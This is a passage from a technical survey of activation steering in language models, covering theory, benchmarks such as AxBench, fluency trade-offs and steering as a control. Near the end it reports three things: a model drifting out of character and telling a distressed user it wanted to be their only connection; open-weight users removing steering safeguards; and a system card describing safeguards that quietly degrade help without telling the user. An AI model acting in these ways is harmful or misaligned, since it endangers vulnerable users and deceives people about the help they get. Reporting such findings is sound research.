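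Because the table is fixed, any useful sensitivity to context must come from the layers after an earlier intervention.

Very strong steering removes even this sensitivity. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that if a constant vector is added at every position, the model's logits approach the same fixed values for every prompt as the strength grows. Each attention and feedforward step normalises its input, which keeps its output within bounds. The added vector can grow without limit, so it eventually outweighs the rest of the residual stream.

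### Why most words become likelier and then less likely

To study ordinary strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a much simpler model. It has no layers, only a freely adjustable vector h for each context and a matrix that turns h into logits. Their analysis makes three further assumptions:

- The vocabulary divides into separate groups of equal size, one for each concept, and each context contains tokens from only one group.
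- A token has one probability after contexts from its own group and a lower one after all other contexts.
- Training has succeeded perfectly, so the model's probabilities match the data.

The steering vector is the usual difference of means, taken over equal numbers of positive and negative contexts. Because the logits are a linear function of h, steering adds the corresponding difference between average logits. The probability of a token z in context c becomes

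p_α(z | c) ∝ p(z | c) · exp(α · M(z))

where M(z) is the average of log p(z) over the positive contexts minus its average over the negative ones.

Suppose "fine" has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 in two positive contexts, and 0.2 and 0.05 in two negative ones. The geometric means are 0.2 and 0.1, so their ratio, exp(M), is 2. At α = 3, steering multiplies the odds of "fine" relative to a word with M = 0 by 2³ = 8.

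This has the same form as the DExperts formula, p · (p⁺ / p⁻)^α, but the model's own average predictions in positive and negative contexts replace the expert and anti-expert. DExperts also recomputes its ratio for every context, while M(z) stays fixed.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then proved that, as α increases, the probability of almost every token rises to a single peak and falls afterwards. Its rate of change is

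p_α(z | c) · [M(z) − (average of M under p_α)]

Stronger steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so the average of M keeps rising. A token gains probability while its M is above the average and loses it once the average is higher. Tokens with the highest M keep gaining because the average never exceeds their M, while those with the lowest lose probability from the start. If M is −1, 0 and 1 for the toy words, the probability of "slow", which has M = 0, rises from 0.245 to 0.333 at α = 1, returns to 0.245 at α = 2 and falls to 0.047 at α = 4.

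Tokens from the target group peak in probability at higher steering strengths than other tokens. This suggests a useful middle range, strong enough to promote the concept but not so strong that the output narrows to a few words. The peaks also vary with context, so no single strength is best for every prompt.

#### The test on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unrealistic, because real contexts mix concepts and few concepts correspond to a clear list of words. They therefore tested the predictions on eleven transformers, from a one-layer network with nine million parameters to a Qwen 3 model with eight billion. The twelve concepts included joy, evil, lying and mathematics. They computed each vector from average activations over 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 comparison texts.

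Among the tokens that were most probable at a very high strength, most rose and then fell in probability as strength increased, and a few rose throughout, as the theorem predicts. However, the formula did not reliably identify which tokens would dominate. The dominant tokens had the most extreme values of M after steering at the final layer, but generally not after steering at a middle layer. This makes sense because the simplified model has no later layers to transform the vector.

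The theory also predicts that the concept's overall probability follows an S-shaped curve. The share of generated texts that expressed the concept mostly followed such a curve, but less clearly for early layers and for difficult concepts such as lying. Some exceptions came from the language model that judged the texts. In one test of "evil", it had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a more precise instruction removed most of the irregularity.

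### Shifting the odds of a concept

A token-level formula is awkward for traits such as narcissism, which have no fixed vocabulary. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, instead treat the model as having a degree of belief in a concept c, and propose that

log [p(c | x) / (1 − p(c | x))] = b + a · m + γ · N^(1 − s)

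Here m is the multiplier on the steering vector and N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt. The constant b gives the log-odds with no steering and no examples. The constant a sets the effect of steering, γ sets the effect of examples, and s makes each additional example count for less. In Bayesian terms, examples supply evidence for the concept, while steering changes its prior odds by the same factor for every input.

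Equal steps in log-odds have unequal effects on probability. If the log-odds of a behaviour are −3 without steering and each unit of steering adds 2, multipliers of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give probabilities of 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95. A model near a probability of 0.5 can therefore change its behaviour abruptly after a small change in the multiplier or a few more examples.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. The model answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a given statement was something it would say. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98 at steering strengths not used to fit the formula. It was about as high for three other models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

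These questions also show that steering did more than add a fixed logit bias. "Yes" matched the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a constant bonus for either word would have helped on one half and hurt on the other. The later layers must have used the same vector to favor "Yes" on some questions and "No" on others.

The high correlation supports the formula's shape but is weaker evidence that the model literally holds and updates beliefs. Bigelow and colleagues fitted four constants to each set of averaged results and limited the main analysis to moderate steering strengths. With very large multipliers, answers approached a 50/50 split between "Yes" and "No", even when the prompt contained many examples. Steering also had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

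### Storing a steering vector in the weights

A constant steering vector can also become part of the model itself. In many networks, each feedforward step ends by adding a bias b₂, a stored vector that is the same for every input:

feedforward output = W₂ · (intermediate values) + b₂

Replacing the bias b₂ with b₂ + αv adds αv to the residual stream at every position, as steering after that layer does. If the architecture has no bias there, a developer can add one. The edited model and the steered model then compute the same values for every prompt, so the edited model's stored policy is the steered model's effective policy. For a vector added at every position, inference-time control and changed weights therefore differ only in where the developer stores the vector.

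Some kinds of steering are not equivalent to adding a constant bias. Contrastive Activation Addition adds its vector only after the user's prompt, whereas a bias would also act on the prompt. Conditional steering depends on the current activations, so no constant bias can reproduce it.

Fine-tuning can also do much more than change biases. A change ΔW to a weight matrix adds ΔW · h to the matrix's output, and this varies with the activations h. If it adds 1 to an activation in one context and 3 in another, a fixed steering vector can match only one of them. Steering also has far fewer adjustable values. In a model with 32 layers and internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, one steering vector per layer provides 131,072 values, while the model has billions of weights.

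#### Steering that depends on the input

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, asked how closely a more flexible kind of steering can imitate fine-tuning. They compared a small change Δh to the input of a feedforward step with small changes to the step's weights. To a first approximation, the effects have the same form, except that steering contributes W · Δh where the weight change contributes ΔW · h. Changing the step's output matrix adds one more term, which steering can supply if it is applied after the step.

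Δh must vary with h for the match to hold in every context. Adila and colleagues therefore train a small function that computes a new shift from each activation. They apply the shift at the end of the layer, where it can also change what the attention step and earlier layers contributed. This method came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning in average accuracy while training 0.04% as many parameters.

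Even so, the two approaches can express different functions. Suppose a layer outputs x + F(x), where x is the stream entering the feedforward step and F(x) is what the step adds. Fine-tuning the step's output matrix can rescale F(x) but not x, giving for example x + 3F(x). Linear steering at the end of the layer rescales the sum, giving for example 2x + 2F(x). In general, producing 2x + 3F(x) requires both. In the experiments, training both together improved on either alone by up to 3.8%, provided a constraint kept them from learning the same change.

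The shifts in these results are trained and depend on the input, so the method is closer to representation fine-tuning than to steering with a fixed vector. The results don't show that a vector made from averaged examples can imitate fine-tuning. The two models may also give different probabilities to some answers even if their accuracy on a task is similar.

### Does steering recreate a natural state?

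One possible explanation of steering is that it takes the model directly to the internal state that a suitable prompt would produce.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that a steered activation has probability zero of exactly matching one produced by a prompt. A model can accept only countably many prompts, and these produce isolated points in a continuous space of activations. The proof assumes random initial weights, and the result still holds after a finite amount of training. It covers steering vectors made from averaged examples as well as random ones.

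The theorem is weaker than it may sound because it concerns only exact equality. It would hold even for a vector too small to noticeably affect the text. It also doesn't rule out a prompt that produces a nearby state or the same answer.

Mishra and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how far steered activations are from those that prompts produce. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations, one token at a time, on three models with roughly one billion parameters or fewer. It succeeded on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When forced to pick the nearest tokens, it usually reproduced the original prompt, which the model answers as it would without steering. Putting up to 64 example answers in the prompt moved the activations further from the steered ones, even when the model's behaviour became more similar. These searches covered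 only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so a closer match may exist.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering and examples in the prompt are not equivalent mechanisms, which contradicts a strong reading of the belief account. But Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts how often the model gives an answer, so it can be accurate even if the underlying activations differ.

#### The same answer from a different edit

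Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, first looked for an edit that clearly changes an internal state. They trained a Qwen model on puzzles in which each move updates a hidden bit according to a known rule, and had it write down the state after every move. They then edited the activations to flip the bit without changing the written text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so the edit had changed a state that the model used in later computation, rather than only changing its answer.

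A steering vector for the first puzzle produced the intended next state in 64% of cases. At most 13.4% of its squared length lay along the directions the successful edit used, although its answers alone made it look like a slightly less effective version of that edit.

Shih and colleagues then compared steering with natural activations on two word tasks. Each prompt contained ten examples, such as "dog" paired with "perro", followed by a new word. In a shuffled version, the same words appeared in the wrong pairs, which hid the task. The steering vector was an average of selected attention outputs from 45 correct prompts. The researchers tried to restore the right answer to shuffled prompts in three ways:

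1. They replaced the last token's activations at one layer with those from the matching correct prompt.
2. They added the steering vector at the same layer, scaled to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts.
3. They added the vector at the larger size that had worked best in earlier trials.

The table shows how much each method raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative. A score of 100% equals the gain from replacing the last token's activations at that layer and all later ones. This replacement restored the right answer for all 64 test prompts.

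| | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activations at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at working size | 54.4% | 82.4% |

The effective vectors were 77 times as large as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama, so they did not work by recreating the natural activations at that layer.

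The models also differed in how much the vector's direction mattered. In Llama, of the vectors tested at the same size, only the one for the right task worked well. In Qwen, three other vectors taken from model activations scored 61% to 67%, higher than the intended vector, while a random vector scored 17.5%. Qwen's improvement is therefore poor evidence that the intended vector represents changing verbs to the past tense.

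The study covered only one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. The one-layer replacement is also a demanding test. In ordinary use, later layers can still attend to the examples at earlier positions, so the last token's activations at one early layer need not contain all the model's information about the task. Steering might still lead to a more natural state in later layers. A further test found no sign that this happens quickly, since subtracting the steering vector a few layers later removed the task-specific effect.

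## How reliable steering is, and what it costs in fluency

A steering vector can work on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on many inputs. Early papers mostly reported averages over a few behaviours, so a developer could not tell from them how a vector would affect a particular request. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) reported the first broad test of how steering vectors affect individual inputs.

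### Vectors that work backwards

Tan and colleagues applied Contrastive Activation Addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Panickssery and colleagues had tested this multiple-choice method on seven behaviours. Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets, most of them from a large collection of questions about personality and behaviour that a language model had written.

For each question, they measured how strongly the model leaned towards the wanted answer:

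propensity = logit of the wanted answer − logit of the opposite answer

They repeated this at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line, which they call steerability, is the gain in propensity per unit of steering. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it should produce. In this invented example, the average looks like a success although the vector works backwards on the second question:

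| | Multiplier −1 | Multiplier 0 | Multiplier 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Question 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.75 |

Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several of them the steering vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions. Steerability scores clustered around a clearly positive value on one dataset about accepting correction, but fell into two separate groups on the dataset about preferring immediate rewards.

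The figure of almost half includes any negative slope, however small, so a vector with no systematic effect would also count as working backwards on about half of the questions. Steering may have done nothing in some of the worst datasets, and Tan and colleagues describe some behaviours as unsteerable. The separate groups are harder to explain this way, because in some datasets every slope in one group was negative.

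Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the training data so that each letter was the wanted answer equally often, but the letter still affected how well the vector worked. Steering worked better on the correction dataset when the wanted answer was B, and on a dataset about whether the model knows that it is a language model when it was A. Steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than steering towards "No". These differences explained much of the variation in some datasets and very little in others. There may be similar biases that nobody has looked for.

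*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering vectors worked more reliably when their examples agreed more closely and when the activations for the wanted and opposite answers were more clearly separated. A developer can check both before using a vector. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between each example's activation difference and the final vector. In the earlier worked example, the differences (2, 2, 0) and (−2, 4, 0) have similarities of 0.71 and 0.89 with their mean, (0, 3, 0), so the agreement is 0.80.

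#### Transfer to new prompts

In practice, a vector has to work under system prompts and user instructions that its makers did not foresee. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged each behaviour, then steered with vectors from other versions of the prompts. Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompts usually stayed easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the average effect was weaker, especially for Qwen.

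The same behaviours also tended to be steerable in both models, with a correlation of 0.77, so success seems to depend more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the model. Vectors transferred better between two prompts if the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both, though this correlation was weak (absolute values of 0.26 for Llama and 0.46 for Qwen). This could limit steering's usefulness, because people often want it when a model would not normally behave as they wish.

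All of these tests measured a choice between two answers. They do not show what the same vectors do to a paragraph of text.

### AxBench and the comparison with prompting

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared how well steering, prompting and fine-tuning control full written answers. They took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of sparse autoencoder features. These concepts tend to concern particular words more than broad behaviours. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and 72 ordinary answers served as the contrast. They tested the methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with two and nine billion parameters.

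Each model then answered ten everyday instructions per concept, at 14 different steering strengths. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for that concept and the other five for the final score. A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for addressing the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

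Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any mark is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent answer that leaves out the concept earns no more than a string of gibberish about it. The table gives the average score for each model over two choices of layer:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
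| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Probe weights | 0.09 | 0.10 |

On the larger model, prompting scored clearly higher than the other methods, and its score was 1.5 times its score on the smaller model. The ordinary steering vector, the difference of means, scored no higher on the larger model than on the smaller one. Prompting had some help from GPT-4o-mini, which wrote a tailored instruction for each concept. The full fine-tuning results covered only 20 concepts.

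The methods in the table also don't divide cleanly into steering and fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it applies a trained change to the model's activations. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains a single direction to both detect and produce a concept. These two methods did far better than vectors computed directly from averages, so much of the gap reflects how much each direction was trained.

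How well a method detected a concept was a poor guide to how well it steered, as Zou and colleagues had also found. The difference of means and the probe both scored 0.94 at recognising concepts in text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the probe ranked second to last of all the methods at steering.

Sparse autoencoders may steer better than their scores suggest. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are low partly because features were poorly labelled, and steering with a mislabelled feature doesn't produce the intended concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled the features using supervised examples and came close to LoRA's score. Relying on those examples gives up some of the autoencoder's main advantage, which is that it finds directions without labelled data.

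Increasing the strength of any steering method always made answers less relevant to the instruction, and in the earlier layers it eventually reduced the concept score too.

### What successful steering does to the text

AxBench's headline score combines control and quality, and it covers only instruction-tuned models. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) measured control and quality separately and compared base models with instruction-tuned ones. They used both versions of three Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and of the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3. Their 60 concepts were everyday ones, such as carrots, kidneys and gymnastics.

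The study compared three steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. The first two steering methods were Inference-Time Intervention, here using a classifier's direction, and Contrastive Activation Addition. The third, Linear AcT, learns to rescale and shift activations from unrelated text so that they resemble those from text about the concept. The prompt was short, such as "You are an expert of carrots", and the fine-tuning was a brief LoRA run on 400 sentences about the concept. For each combination, the model wrote 1,000 continuations of vague requests such as "Describe a place" and "Tell a story".

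A 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model judged the results on the same three scales as in AxBench. To check its scores, Macocco and colleagues scored 1,200 continuations themselves without knowing which method had produced them. Their scores matched the judge's in 84% of cases for the concept and 85% for fluency, but in only 69% for following the instruction. In many of the disagreements, the model being tested had explained the request instead of following it. When asked to "Explain a belief", for instance, it defined the word "belief", which the judge accepted but the humans did not.

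Steering could make base models write about the concept, but whenever it did, fluency and relevance fell sharply. Much of the decline came from repetition. With the concept "carrot", Linear AcT made SmolLM3 repeat "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Contrastive Activation Addition offered the best balance of the three.

Repetition also occurs outside these vague requests. Macocco and colleagues point out that Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian reported it in 2026 in steered summaries, where the source text determines most of the content. Two other recent studies found it in models steered to follow instructions and to adopt personas.

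#### Instruction-tuned models resist

On instruction-tuned models, which almost all chatbots use, the same methods mostly failed to add the concept. Concept scores were barely above those of the unsteered models, and most continuations were indistinguishable from ordinary ones. Fluency stayed close to the maximum, but only because steering had changed so little. Steering also had less effect on larger models than on smaller ones, perhaps because larger models have stronger existing tendencies.

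#### Adding a concept and removing one

Prompting and fine-tuning added concepts more effectively and more fluently than steering, as they had in AxBench. But when Macocco and colleagues gave the models prompts written to provoke toxic replies, all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did. Steering also had some effect on the instruction-tuned models in this test.

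The evidence for the reversal comes from a single kind of removal and from simple prompts, and Macocco and colleagues accept that more elaborate prompts might do better. The scoring may also have favoured steering, because the judge was told to consider only toxicity and ignore coherence. A model that answered an insulting prompt with harmless nonsense would have received full marks.

### Why perplexity can miss the damage

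Steering papers usually check fluency with perplexity. But in Macocco and colleagues' experiments, the rank correlation between perplexity and the judge's fluency scores was zero across 48 combinations of model and method.

The longer a text repeats itself, the lower its perplexity and the better it looks by this measure, because a loop is easy to predict. Suppose a text opens with five tokens that each have a probability of 0.05, then repeats them, with each later token having a probability of 0.9. Its perplexity is 2.3 after 20 tokens and 1.3 after 100. A varied sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10.

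Fluent writing can have the opposite problem. The fine-tuned models often produced ornate sentences with unusual words, which raised perplexity although nothing was wrong with them. These examples come from Macocco and colleagues' tests with the concept "carrot". The last column divides the number of different words by the total number of words, a measure known as the type–token ratio:

| | Perplexity | Type–token ratio |
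|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times in a row | 4.3 | 0.17 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit who dreams of the sun | 17.5 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 | 0.86 |

Macocco and colleagues found that the type–token ratio had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency, the highest of any measure they tried that needs little compute. It works because repetition was the main fault in these texts. A jumble of unrelated words would also have a high ratio, and they doubt that it would be sensitive enough to detect subtler damage from future methods. For existing results, an unchanged perplexity is weak evidence that steering did no harm. There was already a sign of this in 2019, when human ratings of PPLM fell while perplexity hardly changed.

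### Preference rises while task quality falls

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, looked for the reason that strong steering spoils the text. They start with two matched answers to the same question, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities P⁺ and P⁻, then

preference = log(P⁺ / P⁻)

utility = log[(P⁺ + P⁻) / (1 − P⁺ − P⁻)]

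Preference is the model's leaning towards the concept. Utility stands for task quality: how much probability the model still gives to a sensible answer of either kind. An invented example shows how they can part ways:

| | P⁺ | P⁻ | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.41 | −2.94 |
| Moderate steering | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.39 | −2.94 |
| Strong steering | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 3.00 | −6.16 |

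Moderate steering shifts probability from one sensible answer to the other. Strong steering favours the concept even more but makes both answers improbable, so the model will probably write something else. Utility is only a rough measure of quality, because it would also fall if the model wrote a good answer in different words.

Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B while varying the control strength. The tasks covered psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. As the strength increased, preference rose almost linearly at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in either direction until it settled at a low level.

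Scaling up a LoRA update or a direct change to one layer's weights produced curves of much the same shape, so the trade-off isn't unique to steering vectors. Multiplying a fine-tuning update by a large number can also ruin the text, though developers normally use the update at the strength it had in training.

#### Does strong steering leave the familiar range?

Xu and colleagues propose that ordinary text produces activations in a limited region of the space, and that the later layers have learned to process only that region. A small push along the steering vector stays close to it. A large push lands somewhere the later layers cannot interpret, which damages every ability at once. To turn this into a formula, they multiply by a validity factor D, which shrinks as the strength m moves away from a point m₀ inside the familiar region:

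D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)² / L]^(−p)

preference = (α · m + β) · D(m) + b

utility = β′ · D(m) + b′

L and p control how quickly validity decays, α is the effect of the vector on preference, and the remaining constants set the starting levels. With m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 0.5, α = 1, β′ = 4 and the other constants at zero, the formulas give:

| Strength m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity D | 1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
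| Preference | 0 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 1.79 | 1.94 |
| Utility | 4 | 3.58 | 2.83 | 1.79 | 0.97 |

Doubling the steering strength from 4 to 8 raises preference by only 0.15 but lowers utility by 0.82. The experiments followed this pattern, and the fitted curves accounted for more than 95% of the variation in most settings.

A close fit is weaker support than it sounds, partly because the formula is so flexible. It uses separate decay constants for positive and negative strengths, so each preference curve has nine adjustable constants. It can also fit very different outcomes, since preference levels off if p is 0.5, falls back towards its baseline if p is larger, and keeps rising if p is smaller. Xu and colleagues also refitted the curves to the test questions instead of using the earlier fit to predict the results. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, which doesn't use the idea of a familiar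 region, also predicts that strong steering narrows the output to a few words.

Xu and colleagues never measured how far the steered activations were from ordinary ones. A direct test would compare vectors of equal length that push activations outside their usual range by different amounts, and check whether the text gets worse the further they are pushed. Leaving the usual range remains a plausible explanation for the decline, and it agrees with Shih and colleagues' finding that working vectors were dozens of times larger than natural differences. However, the evidence so far shows how the text declines more clearly than it shows why.

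The analysis led to a better way of training vectors, called SPLIT. It rewards the model for keeping both matched answers probable and adds a penalty whenever preference for the wanted one is below a set margin. On the ten AxBench concepts, a SPLIT vector raised Gemma's overall score from 0.50 without steering to 1.65, compared with 1.06 for a difference of means. LoRA trained in the same way scored 1.64. The test had only eight questions per concept, and these differ from AxBench's usual ones, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier table.

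These results also qualify the finding that instruction-tuned models are hard to steer. Even the plain difference of means raised Gemma's concept score from 0.48 to 1.16 out of 2. Macocco and colleagues may have seen a smaller effect partly because of their settings, and they recommend searching for the best settings for each model and goal.

### Varying the strength from token to token

A prompt also changes a model's activations, yet it rarely makes the model repeat itself. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) therefore treated prompting as a form of steering and asked what a vector would have to do to imitate it. They took answers that a model had written under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and ran the model on them with and without the instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations is the change the prompt makes.

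That intervention was very uneven. It was strong at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could have turned either way, and almost absent at many other tokens. An ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at all of them. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, Prompt Steering Replacement, computes a separate strength from each token's activations h:

h′ = h + α · λ(h) · z, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

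Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall control strength, and z, w and b are learned during training. If w · h + b is 2 at one token and −0.5 at the next, the first token receives twice the vector and the second receives none of it. The best version steers this way at every layer and is trained to make the steered activations match those that prompting produces.

On AxBench, steering with varying strength scored 0.871 with Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. Varying the strength explains only part of this result. Constant vectors trained in the same way at every layer reached 0.783 and 1.053, and at a single layer of the larger model, constant and varying strength scored nearly the same (0.903 and 0.900). A simple difference of means scored 0.322 in that single-layer setting, and most of the improvement over it came from the training.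 On the smaller model, the gain over prompting came with a noticeable loss of relevance.

Heyman and Vandeputte tested steering on three undesirable personas, adjusting its strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. With their method, two Llama models expressed the personas slightly more strongly than with prompting, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so considerably more strongly (83.9 against 71.6 out of 100). A difference-of-means vector at one layer scored only 29 to 35, which suggests that plain vectors can achieve little when fluency has to stay high.

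Exact instructions about format were harder. Gemma 2 9B followed 71.9% of them with the best steering method and 85.7% with prompting. Some instructions specify a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single vector for "several sections" cannot supply it. Combining prompting with single-layer steering raised accuracy to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. In Mistral 7B, the same combination raised accuracy from 61.8% to 85.5% but lowered coherence from 81.5 to 75.5.

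This method needs successful examples for each new attribute and a training run. The persona tests started from 1,000 prompted answers per trait, which a judge then filtered, while AxBench supplies 72 examples per concept. The method is still much less work than fine-tuning a whole model, but more than computing a vector from two averages, which can be done in a few minutes.

### Steering in several steps

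Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, gave up the fixed direction altogether. Their method, FLAS, trains a small network v that reads the current activations and a description of the concept in ordinary words, then moves the activations in several steps:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T / N) · v(hₖ, tₖ, concept)

N is the number of steps (normally three), tₖ is the time at step k, and the total time T serves as the control strength. If v always returned the same vector, this would be ordinary steering at strength T. Because v depends on the activations, a token that already shows the concept can receive a smaller push. Suppose the activation is a single number h, with v = 3 − h and T = 2. In three steps, a token that starts at 0 moves to 2, 2.67 and then 2.89, while one that starts at 2 ends at 2.96, so the first moves three times as far.

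FLAS can steer towards concepts that were not in its training data because it uses a description of the concept in words. On these concepts, it scored 1.015 with Gemma 2 2B and 1.113 with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. FLAS also used the same strength for every concept, whereas other steering methods on AxBench can use the best strength for each one.

FLAS's lead over prompting is large on the smaller model, but its lead of 0.022 on the larger one is too small to show that it is better. Jin and colleagues estimate that choosing a different 100 concepts could shift FLAS's score on the smaller model by almost 0.04 in either direction, and the prompting scores came from earlier papers that used a different list of held-out concepts. Using several steps did improve the score on the smaller model, where a one-step version reached only 0.837.

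The comparison with prompting is also uneven because FLAS and Prompt Steering Replacement learned from AxBench answers written by a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, while the prompted Gemma models had no such training. GPT-4o-mini also graded FLAS's output, so FLAS may have learned traits that this judge rates highly.

The benchmark also doesn't check whether an answer is true. In one example that Jin and colleagues present as a success, the user asked why stars are invisible in cities, and the concept was "numerical references". The steered answer mentioned 181,000 artificial lights, $1,200 in environmental damage and 75 stars in rural areas, none of which makes much sense as an explanation. The judge gave it full marks for addressing the question and an overall score of 1.2. The prompted answer scored zero because the judge found no numerical references.

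FLAS needs far more preparation than a steering vector. Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 concepts, and on Gemma 2 2B it overtook prompting only once it had been trained on between 1,900 and 5,500. Its network has 98 million parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B model, and every new base model needs its own network. The network also runs at each generated token, so generation took 1.5 times as long on the 2B model and 1.4 times as long on the 9B model.

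## What these controls leave in the model

Switching off a guided decoder or removing a steering vector restores the original model exactly, because neither changes the weights. Some argue from this that inference-time control is incomplete, since the weights keep whatever knowledge and tendencies they had, whoever runs the model can switch the control off, and the control affects only what its classifier or direction represents.

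### Knowledge and tendencies stay in the weights

A model can lose access to knowledge while a control is on. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Accuracy on those facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also invented answers more often. Steering the fine-tuned model away from hallucination brought the rate of invented answers back to its original level, but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. The weights were the same in both tests, so the model still stored the facts it failed to give, and turning off the steering would bring accuracy back to 93%.

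Tendencies persist in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes work by Lu and colleagues on chatbots drifting out of character. They recorded a model's average activations when it answered as its usual assistant and when it played more than 275 other characters, and called the difference between the two averages the Assistant Axis. In a long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the assistant end of this axis and eventually told the user that it wanted to be their only connection.

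Their remedy, activation capping, changes an activation h only if its component along the axis falls below a threshold τ. If v is the axis scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h + (τ − h · v) · v if h · v < τ, and h′ = h otherwise

With τ = 5, a component of 3 rises to 5 and a component of 7 stays at 7. Under this control, the model warned the user that isolation was unhealthy. But the weights still produce the drift, so the cap has to correct it at every token where it occurs.

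### Who can switch the control off

Ostermann and colleagues count reversibility among the advantages of steering, since a developer can adjust or remove a vector without retraining. But reversibility becomes a weakness if safety depends on the vector. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the company's filters or vectors, while a customer who uses it on the company's servers can't remove them.

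That person can also fine-tune the model, so safety training isn't permanent either. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that even fine-tuning with no harmful aim can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Fine-tuning takes more effort than leaving out an inference-time control, though, because it requires data and computing time.

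Customers may not know when a company has turned on a control. In June 2026, Anthropic documented steering as a possible control in a released product in the system card for Claude Fable 5, a report on the model's tests and safeguards published with it. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card's description of new limits on requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. If a classifier detected such a request, the safeguards would make the model less effective through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", without telling the user.

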